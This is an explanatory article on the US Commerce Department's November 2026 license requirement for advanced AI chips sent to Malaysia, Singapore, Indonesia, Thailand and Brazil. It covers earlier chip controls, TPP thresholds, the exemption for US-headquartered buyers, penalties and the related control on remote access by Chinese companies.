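# US license requirements for AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

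## How did the United States control AI chip exports before November 2026?

On November 19, 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring a license for advanced AI chips sent to, or transferred within, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, which means chips moving to a place, user or use that the original export did not allow. The rule exempted qualifying companies based in the United States and limited the computing power that data centers abroad may supply to Chinese companies.

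Until that day, most companies in the five countries could buy the same chips without a license, but companies with a Chinese parent needed one.

### Licenses, country groups and chips made abroad

An export license is the government's permission for a particular sale to a particular buyer. BIS issues licenses for goods with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). When a sale requires a license, the seller must apply and can go ahead if the application is approved. BIS and other agencies judge the application by a standard set in the EAR, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. The EAR also contain license exceptions, which let sellers make some sales without applying if they meet the conditions.

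The EAR still apply to goods after they leave the United States. Sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its end user or end use within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either can require a license, so a distributor in Singapore may need a US license to sell a server to another company in Singapore.

Whether a sale needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. BIS gives each type of item a control entry, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips, and sorts countries into groups. Three groups matter for chips: D:1 (countries of national security concern), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists the 22 members of D:5 at the start of 2025, including China, Russia,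 Iran and North Korea. The chip rules treat Macau like a member of D:5, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil belong to none of the three groups.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and firms in other countries build them into servers. US law applies to these foreign-made goods through the foreign direct product rule. In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS expanded an earlier version of the rule to cover any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Under the version for AI chips, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it meets two tests.

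To meet the first test, an item must be an advanced AI chip, or a computer or component covered by the related control entries. It must also be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a factory that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Advanced chip factories depend on American equipment and design software, so in practice Nvidia's chips from Taiwan meet this test.

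The second test is where the item is going. For years it covered only certain destinations and buyers. In January 2025 BIS extended it to every destination, as the law firm Covington reported in *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). A chip built into a server is still controlled, because the second test also covers chips that will be built into a computer, and servers containing such chips have their own control entry, 4A090.

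Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that a shipment needs a license. It means that BIS can require one.

### How BIS measures a chip

The limits in entry 3A090 rest on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each of these operations consists of a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' data sheets normally count the two separately, so multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length gives the same result. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation excludes "sparse" speeds, which depend on skipping zeros in the data.

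Nvidia's H200 data center chip performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The TPP is the same at 8 bits because the chip runs twice as fast. The older H100 has the same TPP, since the H200's advantage is in its memory. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the entry, if its TPP is at least 4,800. It also falls there with a TPP of only 1,600 if its performance density is at least 5.92, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb set out in *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Without the density limit, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. A second paragraph, 3A090.b, catches weaker data center chips:

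- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The H200 is more than three times over the main limit.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS released its first rule on AI chips on October 7, 2022. The rule created entries 3A090 and 4A090 and required a license to send the items to China. The original limits covered chips that were fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with a slower connection. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to those versions by basing the limits on TPP and density.

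BIS published both rules as interim final rules, which take effect before the agency collects public comments. When companies complained about the lack of warning, BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese users time to stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

In the 2023 rule, BIS also extended the license requirement beyond China to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those that also belong to either of two groups of closer US partners. The extension covered Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, among others, but not the five countries.

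The other change did affect these countries. From November 17, 2023, a seller needed a license for any buyer that was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) was headquartered there, wherever the buyer operated. A seller therefore needed a license to supply a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not to supply the same chips to a Malaysian-owned competitor. BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for the subsidiary.

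A Chinese company could still rent the competitor's chips over the internet because BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing capacity is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a worldwide system. The AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, required a license for 3A090.a chips sent to any country. It sorted countries into three tiers. The tiers of the destination and the buyer's home country determined how hard the license would be to get and whether a seller could ship without applying for one.

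The top tier included the United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Germany. Companies from these countries could receive chips within the top tier under a license exception. The bottom tier consisted of the D:5 countries and Macau, for which BIS would review license applications with a presumption of denial. All other countries were in the middle tier, including the five covered by the later rule.

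AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) set a cap of 790,000,000 TPP for each middle-tier country for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval up to the cap and deny applications beyond it. A government could double its cap by giving Washington security assurances. The basic cap equaled 49,901 H100 chips per country, according to a calculation by the Washington think tank CSIS that the market research firm TrendForce reported. That is about 15,830 TPP per chip, which agrees with the calculation above. One buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license if the seller notified BIS.

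Large data center operators from top-tier countries could also apply for a general approval covering their data centers in many countries. Chips sent under that approval would not count against the host country's cap, but an operator could place no more than 7% of its computing power in any one middle-tier country. Operators from middle-tier countries could seek a similar approval one country at a time. Even a US cloud company would have needed either the general approval or a license for a large data center in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule is less strict for US companies on this point.

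None of this was put into practice. Companies had 120 days, until May 15, 2025, to comply, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). On May 13, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised to rescind the rule formally and replace it "in the future," according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The replacement took 18 months, although in 2025 officials drafted a narrower rule aimed at Malaysia and Thailand.

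### An easier path for sales to China

The administration loosened the rules for China but left those for third countries unchanged. In August 2025, BIS approved sales to China of two weaker chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service. A broader change followed on January 15, 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau.

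The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which excludes the B200. Under the policy, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and they may not delay American customers' orders. An independent US laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country. The applicant must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

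BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China and for H200s reexported to China from a third country. From January 2026, a company in Shanghai could have an application for H200s considered on its merits, but its own subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial for the same chips. The January rule therefore gave Chinese buyers a possible legal way to obtain these chips, but not through the five countries.

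### The confusion of May 2026

By the spring of 2026, it was unclear which rules still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations, but BIS was not enforcing it. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the press release announcing non-enforcement was a rule, and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress before it could take effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in force. If so, a large shipment of H200s to Brazil needed a license or other authorization, regardless of what BIS had told its enforcement staff.

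Rosenbaum and Levitt expected the decision to change little in practice because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything (*BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Their view seems the better guide for sellers, and BIS did not reverse course.

A more practical problem concerned the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers. When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, from a separate section of the EAR into the new worldwide license requirement. BIS then stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, which left it unclear whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too.

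BIS answered on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It said the requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's decision not to enforce that rule helped only buyers without a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS also said that "bona fide operators" of data centers did not have to stop using chips they already had, but it did not define the term, as Rosenbaum and Levitt pointed out.

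### What needed a license on November 18, 2026

On the day before the new rule, how the United States treated an H200 server bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil depended almost entirely on who the buyer was.

| Buyer or transaction | License needed in practice? |
|---|---|
| Locally owned company | No |
| Subsidiary of a US, Japanese or European company | No |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
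| Company on the Entity List, the BIS list of restricted foreign parties | Yes, usually refused |
| Locally owned company that the seller knows will send the server on to China | Yes |
| Locally owned data center that rents computing power to Chinese companies | Generally no |

A locally owned company could buy any number of servers without a license, so BIS had no application to review before the chips shipped. The seller had to find out for itself who owned the buyer and where the servers would go. If the buyer later sent them to China without a license, it broke US law, but by then the seller no longer had the chips.

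## What does the rule require for shipments to the five countries?

Under the November 2026 rule, before a seller ships chips to a buyer in one of the five countries, BIS learns who the buyer is and what the chips are for, unless the buyer qualifies for the exemption for US companies.

The license requirement depends on where the chips are going. A seller needs a license to ship to Malaysia, for example, even if the buyer has a clean record and nothing about the order looks suspicious. Not knowing the buyer's plans is no defense for shipping without one. The remote-access control in the same rule, by contrast, applies only when a party to the sale has "knowledge" that the chips will supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

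BIS put the requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii) of the EAR, among its "regional stability" controls. As Morrison Foerster explains, BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, restored the older one for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added the five countries by name. BIS did not add the five to any of those groups, so the new requirement does not change the EAR's rules for other goods shipped there.

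### Chips, servers, software and technology

Morrison Foerster describes the goods as "covered advanced computing items" and related software and technology. It gives a detailed list for the remote-access control:

- chips in entry 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph, 3A090.c;
- computers and components in entry 4A090;
- related ".z" items in other control entries; and
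- associated software and technology.

The firm uses the same term for both controls, so the list of chips covered for the five countries is probably the same as the other control's list, or very close to it. Either way, it includes the H200 and B200.

Data center equipment often encrypts data, so a server with advanced AI chips might belong in one of the EAR's separate entries for encryption products, such as 5A002. The .z paragraph keeps such a server under the chip controls. "Technology" in the EAR means technical information, such as the designs and process details a factory would need to make a controlled chip. A company can therefore need a license to send files to Malaysia even if it ships no hardware.

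The rule requires a license for any number of chips, whether the shipment is one server with eight H200s or a thousand such servers. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, it has no allowance for small buyers.

In the rule, BIS calls the goods "advanced SI semiconductors" and "advanced SI items", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". In a footnote, BIS attributes the wording to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Ordinary AI chips already on the market are "SI semiconductors" if they exceed the technical limits.

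### Exports, reexports and in-country transfers

The requirement applies to exports from the United States, reexports from other countries and in-country transfers. It covers servers built in Taiwan because BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. Without that scope, BIS would have needed another legal basis to control a Taiwanese company's sale of Taiwanese-made servers to Malaysia.

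Whoever makes the shipment or transfer is responsible for obtaining any required license. For a direct sale from the United States, that is normally the American exporter. For a sale from Taiwan, it is the Taiwanese company, and for a resale within Malaysia, it is the Malaysian owner of the servers. Foreign companies can apply to BIS themselves through the same online system that American exporters use.

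The license requirement also applies to in-country transfers of hardware that arrived before the rule. Under the five-country requirement, a Malaysian company that bought H200 servers in 2025 can keep running them without a license, but it needs one to sell them to another Malaysian company in 2027.

### How BIS judges an application

An application identifies the goods, their value, the parties and the intended use. BIS usually consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and it can attach conditions to a license, such as a ban on resale.

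BIS reviews license applications for the five countries case by case, according to *美國防堵AI遠端存取漏洞 新加坡與大馬等五國晶片出口管制升級* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. A press summary is weaker evidence than the regulation, but this one is plausible because BIS chose case-by-case review for the remote-access control in the same rule.

Case-by-case review favors neither approval nor denial. A Malaysian buyer cannot count on approval, whereas under the AI Diffusion Rule it could have until its country's quota ran out. But there is also no fixed national quota. The strictness of the requirement will depend on how BIS uses its discretion.

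Because BIS eased its policy toward China in January 2026, a Malaysian-owned company and a company in Shanghai now face the same basic standard for an H200 on paper, although the Shanghai company's supplier must meet extra conditions.

### License exceptions

Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed several of the AI Diffusion Rule's license exceptions but kept Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM). BIS created ACM for companies that develop, produce or store advanced chips and servers. A factory that assembles servers could use the exception if it meets the conditions, but ACM does not cover data centers that run them.

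An older exception, Notified Advanced Computing, dates from 2023. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes it as part of a notification system for chips just below the restricted threshold. The H200 is too powerful for this exception. To make a large purchase of current data center chips, a buyer in the five countries must therefore either qualify for the US-company exemption or wait for its supplier to get a license.

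### When the requirement took effect

BIS (2026) announced the rule in a press release dated November 15 and filed the text for public inspection on November 16. The requirement took effect on November 19, when the rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so sellers had three days to read the text before they had to comply.

BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice and comment. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterward.

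The rule has a "conditional 30-day savings clause for qualifying en-route shipments", according to Morrison Foerster. A savings clause lets a transaction that began under the old rules finish under them. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar clause. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it required the goods to be aboard a carrier on their way to a port on the compliance date, and the shipment to be complete within 30 days. If the new clause follows that model, a shipment had to be moving by November 19 and must be complete by December 19. Goods that were only under contract, or finished but still in the manufacturer's warehouse, would not qualify.

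Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrongly reported that companies with "pending or ongoing chip sales" had 90 days to obtain licenses. BIS gave the 90 days to data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to companies from China, the other D:5 countries or Macau, as Stan (2026) correctly reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A seller who relied on Johnson's version and sent new servers to Thailand in December without a license would have broken the law, unless the buyer was exempt.

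### An example from Taiwan to Malaysia

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker sells 100 servers, each with eight H200s, to a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor, the state next to Singapore. None of the companies has a Chinese parent, and the data center has no Chinese customers. All the transactions take place after November 19, 2026, and the savings clause does not apply.

1. The server maker receives the chips in Taiwan. It needs no license under the five-country requirement because Taiwan is not on the list.
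2. It ships the finished servers to Johor. This is a reexport to Malaysia, so the server maker needs a license.
3. The data center installs the servers and later moves some of them to another of its buildings in Malaysia. The user and the use stay the same, so it needs no new license unless the original one restricts the location.
4. The data center sells 20 servers to another Malaysian-owned company. This is an in-country transfer, and the data center needs a license. The server maker's license does not help unless it already covers the second company.
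5. The second company sells the 20 servers to a Japanese company for use in Japan. It needs no license under the five-country requirement because the servers are leaving Malaysia for a country that is not on the list. Conditions in the earlier licenses could still restrict the sale.

Before November 19, none of these steps needed a license in practice. The fourth step may be the easiest to overlook, because both companies are Malaysian, the servers stay in Malaysia and no American takes part.

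Whether that step requires a license depends on who owns the second company. A subsidiary of a US company could receive the servers without a license if the seller met the reporting conditions. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a license even before the new rule. If the data center kept the 20 servers and rented out their computing power, it would not be transferring them to the customer. The remote-access control is meant for such rentals.

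### Penalties

The Export Control Reform Act sets the penalties. For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS does not have to prove that the company meant to break the law. For a willful violation, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and sentence an individual to up to 20 years in prison.

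Because AI servers are expensive, the civil penalty is the larger financial risk. If the Johor data center sold its 20 servers for $300,000 each without a license, the transaction would be worth $6 million and the maximum civil penalty would be $12 million.

BIS can also bar a company from receiving goods that are subject to the EAR. For a foreign company with no money or staff in the United States, this may matter more than a fine, because a data center depends on a continuing supply of American technology. The EAR also prohibit anyone from buying, using, financing or servicing an item they know was exported or transferred illegally. A bank or maintenance contractor in Malaysia could therefore violate US law without shipping any chips.

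### Chip designers in the five countries

The rule also affects companies in the five countries that design chips and pay factories elsewhere to make them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data center chips unless they can show otherwise in one of several accepted ways. The new rule leaves fewer of these ways for designers in countries that face a license requirement. 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS had sharply cut back a fast track through approved packaging companies, to stop Chinese firms from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries. A genuine chip designer in Singapore may now find it harder to get even a harmless advanced chip made.

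### Adding countries and punishing evasion

The rule lets the Commerce Secretary, currently Howard Lutnick, add countries to the list of five. He must consult either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, but does not need the agreement of either.

BIS described the test for being on the list in two ways. It wrote in the rule's summary that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and in the background section it called the risk "unacceptable". Whether a country's risk is higher than normal depends on how it compares with other countries, while calling the risk unacceptable is a judgment about how much the United States should accept, but both tests leave the Secretary wide discretion.

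BIS also warned that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It would consider these measures against such a country:

- restrictions on imports from it;
- new license requirements for advanced chips; and
- a lower status in the US export control system.

The last of these could affect trade well beyond AI, because a country's group helps determine which other goods need a license. Import restrictions would need a legal basis outside the EAR, which govern exports. For the five countries, a new license requirement would add little unless BIS also narrowed the US-company exemption. The threat matters more for neighboring countries not yet on the list, since smugglers could move their business there.

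BIS promised only to "consider" these measures, so none is automatic. Tolerating evasion could mean anything from official complicity to weak customs checks. This vagueness gives Washington room to bargain, but makes it hard for other governments to know how much enforcement would be enough.

BIS threatened companies and individuals involved in evasion with temporary export bans and addition to the Entity List. Within days, on November 23, it added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list with immediate effect, according to the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). Three have "Megaspeed" in their names. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. BIS has so far not announced any of the measures it threatened against countries.

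## Which buyers are exempt?

A seller can ship advanced AI chips to the five countries without a license if the chips are going to a US company and the required reports are filed. A company counts as a US company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary qualifies, even if all its staff work in Kuala Lumpur, because Microsoft is headquartered in Washington State.

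The reports are the only condition BIS mentions in the rule's summary. BIS mentions no minimum company size, no cap on the number of chips, and no requirement to apply for approval first.

The exemption lifts only the five-country license requirement, which BIS imposed "in addition to the current license requirements". The older controls on Chinese-owned buyers and Entity List companies still apply, as does the remote-access control.

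According to *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the AI Diffusion Rule's license exception for companies from top-tier countries used a similar test, but the company receiving the chips also had to be in one of those countries. That exception covered a Japanese company's data center in Germany but not an American company's data center in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule exempts the American company's data center in Malaysia but not a Japanese company's data center there.

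### Ultimate consignees and end users

BIS writes in the summary that the exemption covers chips "destined to" US companies. Morrison Foerster more precisely describes it as an exclusion for transactions to qualifying "ultimate consignees or end users". In the EAR, the ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the goods, not a freight forwarder or other go-between. The end user is the party abroad that receives and ultimately uses them.

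A company that buys servers for its own data center is both the buyer and the user, but one company can also buy servers that another uses. Under Morrison Foerster's wording, the sale seems to be exempt if either company is American. BIS's phrase "destined to" does not make clear whether that is enough, so a cautious seller would apply for a license unless both are American.

### The reports

In the summary, BIS mentions "certain reporting requirements" but does not say what a report must contain. Morrison Foerster writes that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report, meaning whoever ships the chips or hands them over. Stan writes instead that the exempt US companies file the reports monthly.

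Morrison Foerster is probably right about who reports. The firm was advising clients on the regulation itself, and under the EAR the party making a shipment is normally responsible for showing that it did not need a license. Stan is the only source for the monthly schedule.

If Morrison Foerster is right, a Taiwanese server maker that supplies Microsoft in Johor must report those sales, presumably to BIS. The exemption depends on the reports, so if the company fails to file them, it has probably made an unlicensed shipment. Microsoft therefore has a reason to check its supplier's reports.

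Reports also give BIS less control than license applications do. BIS can refuse an application before the chips leave the factory. If sellers report once a month, BIS may not learn of an exempt shipment until weeks after it arrives.

Malaysia's government wants similar information. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The sellers' reports could help identify American buyers if the US government shared them, while license applications would identify most other buyers.

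### How the test applies to different buyers

The table applies the test to new shipments of H200 servers. "Probably" and "unclear" mark cases that the wording of the exemption does not settle.

| Buyer or arrangement | Exempt? |
|---|---|
| US cloud company's own data center in Johor | Yes |
| US company's own servers in a Malaysian landlord's building | Yes |
| Malaysian data center that buys servers and rents them to a US company | Unclear; probably not if the US company only has remote access |
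| Singaporean cloud company | No |
| Japanese or European company's data center in Thailand | No |
| Joint venture in which a US company holds a clear majority | Probably |
| Joint venture owned half by a US company and half by a local one | Unclear |
| US-based subsidiary of a Singaporean company | Probably |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | No |

The Singaporean cloud company needs a license even if all its customers are American or its shares trade on a New York stock exchange, because it is still headquartered in Singapore.

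For the Chinese subsidiary, the new requirement changes little, because its suppliers have needed a license since 2023.

Companies often keep their own servers in someone else's building, an arrangement called colocation. The landlord provides space, electricity and cooling but does not own or use the chips. If the tenant is American, it is both the ultimate consignee and the end user, even though the servers go to the landlord's address.

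If a Malaysian data center operator buys the servers and rents them to an American company, the operator is the ultimate consignee. The American company might still be the end user if its own staff run the machines and nobody else can use them. Its claim is much weaker if it only sends work to them over the internet. BIS has long treated such remote use as buying a service, so the operator would normally be the end user.

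These distinctions may matter more in Southeast Asia than in the United States. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that data centers companies had built for themselves made up 48% of operating capacity in the United States in June 2026, and describes Southeast Asia as having a different model. The exemption is easiest to apply when one company owns and runs both the building and the servers. When several companies share these roles, the seller has to work out whose headquarters counts.

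**Joint ventures.** Suppose a US company and a Malaysian partner set up a company in Johor to run a data center. The new company has its headquarters in Malaysia, so it is exempt only if its ultimate parent is American. If the US company holds 80% of the shares and controls the board, it is fairly clearly the parent.

If the two partners each own half the venture, it may have two parents or none. Or the US company might hold only 40% but run the data center under a management contract. BIS gives no ownership percentage in the summary, so a seller in either situation would be safer applying for a license. Investment funds raise a similar problem, because a fund's managers may be in New York while most of its money comes from elsewhere.

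**Foreign companies with a US subsidiary.** The test exempts a company if either its headquarters or its ultimate parent is in the United States. A Singaporean group's subsidiary with headquarters in California meets the first condition. Read literally, the exemption would let the subsidiary, but not its parent, receive servers for a data center in Malaysia without a license.

BIS may not have intended this and could revise the wording after the comment period. A Chinese group could not use the same route, because the 2023 requirement applies to any buyer whose ultimate parent is in China. For other foreign groups, much depends on what counts as a headquarters. Registering a company in Delaware is unlikely to be enough if its managers all work in Singapore.

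### When an exempt company passes its chips on

An exemption applies to the buyer and does not carry over when the chips are resold. A US cloud company that sells servers from its Johor data center to a Malaysian company needs a license, even if the servers reached Johor without one, because the sale is an in-country transfer to a buyer that is not exempt.

Resales will become common as data centers age, because cloud companies replace their servers every few years and often sell the old ones through brokers. An H100 will still exceed the performance limit when its first owner replaces it. A US company would therefore need a license to sell its H100 servers to a broker in Malaysia or Singapore, but not to ship them back to the United States.

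Other ways of passing on the chips have different results:

- **Selling to another US company in Malaysia.** The buyer is exempt, so the seller needs no license if it meets the reporting conditions.
- **Leasing the machines to a Malaysian company.** If the Malaysian company takes possession of the servers and runs them, the end user has changed and the US company needs a license.
- **Renting out computing power.** This is not a transfer, so the US company can sell computing power to Malaysian customers without a license.
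- **Selling the subsidiary that owns the data center.** This case is unclear. If a Malaysian group buys the shares, the subsidiary's ultimate parent is no longer American. But the servers stay where they are and the same legal entity goes on using them, so arguably there has been no in-country transfer.

The last case could become a loophole. To avoid applying for a license, a local group could let a US company equip a data center and then buy the whole business. If the two had agreed on this from the start, BIS could argue that the local group was the real recipient. BIS would find it harder to challenge a sale made several years later without a prior agreement.

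### The case for the exemption

BIS did not explain the exemption in the summary or in its press release. In the press release, it said that the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". That commitment would fit an exemption for law-abiding local companies as well as it fits one for American companies.

A better argument for the exemption is that the US can supervise the exempt companies. US investigators can demand records from a company's headquarters and question its executives, and a court can seize its assets. A large cloud company would also risk its worldwide business by making a few illegal sales, while a trading company in Singapore with a rented office and no other business has much less to lose.

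The Biden administration also gave large American operators an easier path, but they had to apply for it, so BIS could examine each one before the chips shipped. The November 2026 exemption requires no application or prior review. The supervision argument is convincing for Microsoft or Amazon, but the exemption covers a US company founded last month on the same terms.

The exemption also protects American business abroad. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that US and Chinese technology companies have pledged billions of dollars of investment in Southeast Asia. Without the exemption, American companies would need a US license each time they equipped a data center there, and a slow decision could leave a finished building empty.

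A year earlier, the Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) had argued in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that curbing chip smuggling in Malaysia would create more opportunities for US companies in Southeast Asia. He hoped that Malaysia's data centers would run on American technology. His argument supports tighter control of smuggling, but it does not show that American buyers should have an advantage over Malaysian ones. Nvidia sells to both and loses a sale whenever a local buyer gives up on getting a license, so the exemption helps American cloud companies more than American chipmakers.

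### The case against it

If a Malaysian cloud company and an American one order the same servers from the same factory for the same industrial park, only the Malaysian company has to wait for a license, which BIS may refuse. The American company can have its servers as soon as they are ready, and the Malaysian company's customers can rent computing power from it in the meantime.

How unfair this is in practice will depend on how quickly BIS approves ordinary applications. If approval takes a few weeks, local companies will face extra paperwork and some delay. If it takes many months, they may lose customers for good, and banks may hesitate to lend to a data center that might never receive its chips. Japanese and European companies have the same complaint, although the AI Diffusion Rule had placed many of their home countries in the same top tier as the United States.

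A company's headquarters is a fairly poor guide to who uses its chips, which makes the unequal treatment harder to justify. A data center's users are its customers, and an American cloud company may have customers all over the world, while a Malaysian company may serve only Malaysian hospitals. BIS deals with Chinese customers separately, through the remote-access control, which also applies to American companies. The five-country requirement therefore mainly serves to prevent the physical diversion of chips. BIS can learn something from a company's headquarters about who will be accountable for the chips, but not where the chips are.

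Some ideas in Cotton's letter would test the risk more directly. He proposed that the United States help Malaysia screen the owners of its many new data center companies for Chinese involvement. He also suggested putting software in the chips to prevent diversion and clearing shipments of those chips through customs faster, and he pointed to the administration's plan to explore ways of verifying a chip's location. A company could pass or fail checks like these whether its headquarters were in Malaysia or the United States.

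## What if a data center in the five countries serves Chinese companies?

A data center in Malaysia that serves Chinese companies may need a license even if the five-country requirement does not apply to it. The November 2026 rule also contains the remote-access control, in the new section 744.24 of the EAR, which depends on who uses the computing power rather than where the chips go. It therefore covers data centers in Japan or Germany as well as in the five countries, and the US-company exemption does not apply to it.

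### Why renting chips was not an export

In October 2008, a company asked BIS whether the EAR applied to the fairly new business of letting customers store data or run programs on someone else's computers over a network. BIS (2009) answered the following January that the EAR did not cover the service. The lawyer Thomas DeButts (2014) explained that this held only if the provider did not export controlled software or technology. A provider exported a controlled program if it sent the customer a copy, but not if it ran the program on its own machines and returned the results. BIS (2014) kept to this position when a company asked about online stores whose customers use software in the cloud without downloading it.

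Both opinions predate the AI chip controls. Under the opinions, Chinese-owned companies abroad could still rent computing power after BIS barred most AI chip sales to them.

Before November 2026, BIS had narrowed this gap slightly. In May 2025, it warned that suppliers might need a license if they knew that a cloud provider would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training remained unrestricted. The January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, required buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, but only for chips sold under that policy.

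Congress has considered a broader solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to an item much as it controls the item's export. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate would also have to pass it. In June, Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) still listed wider powers over remote access among the proposals pending in Congress, and there is no sign of a Senate vote since then. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

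BIS acted without the bill by requiring a license for the chips themselves if they will serve large Chinese customers. It did not declare that renting out computing power is an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the new rule narrows the old position without fully overturning it.

This method seems to leave out data centers in the United States. The license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and sending chips from an American warehouse to a data center in Virginia is none of these. A Chinese company that loses its computing power in Johor might be able to rent some in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap because it would cover the rental.

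### Which customers count

The control applies the headquarters test from the 2023 license requirement to a data center's customers. A customer counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. In practice this mostly affects Chinese companies, but Russian and Iranian ones count too. An American company's office in Shanghai does not count. BIS also covers "direct or indirect access", so a Chinese company cannot avoid the control by renting through a Singaporean reseller, at least if the supplier or the data center knows about the arrangement.

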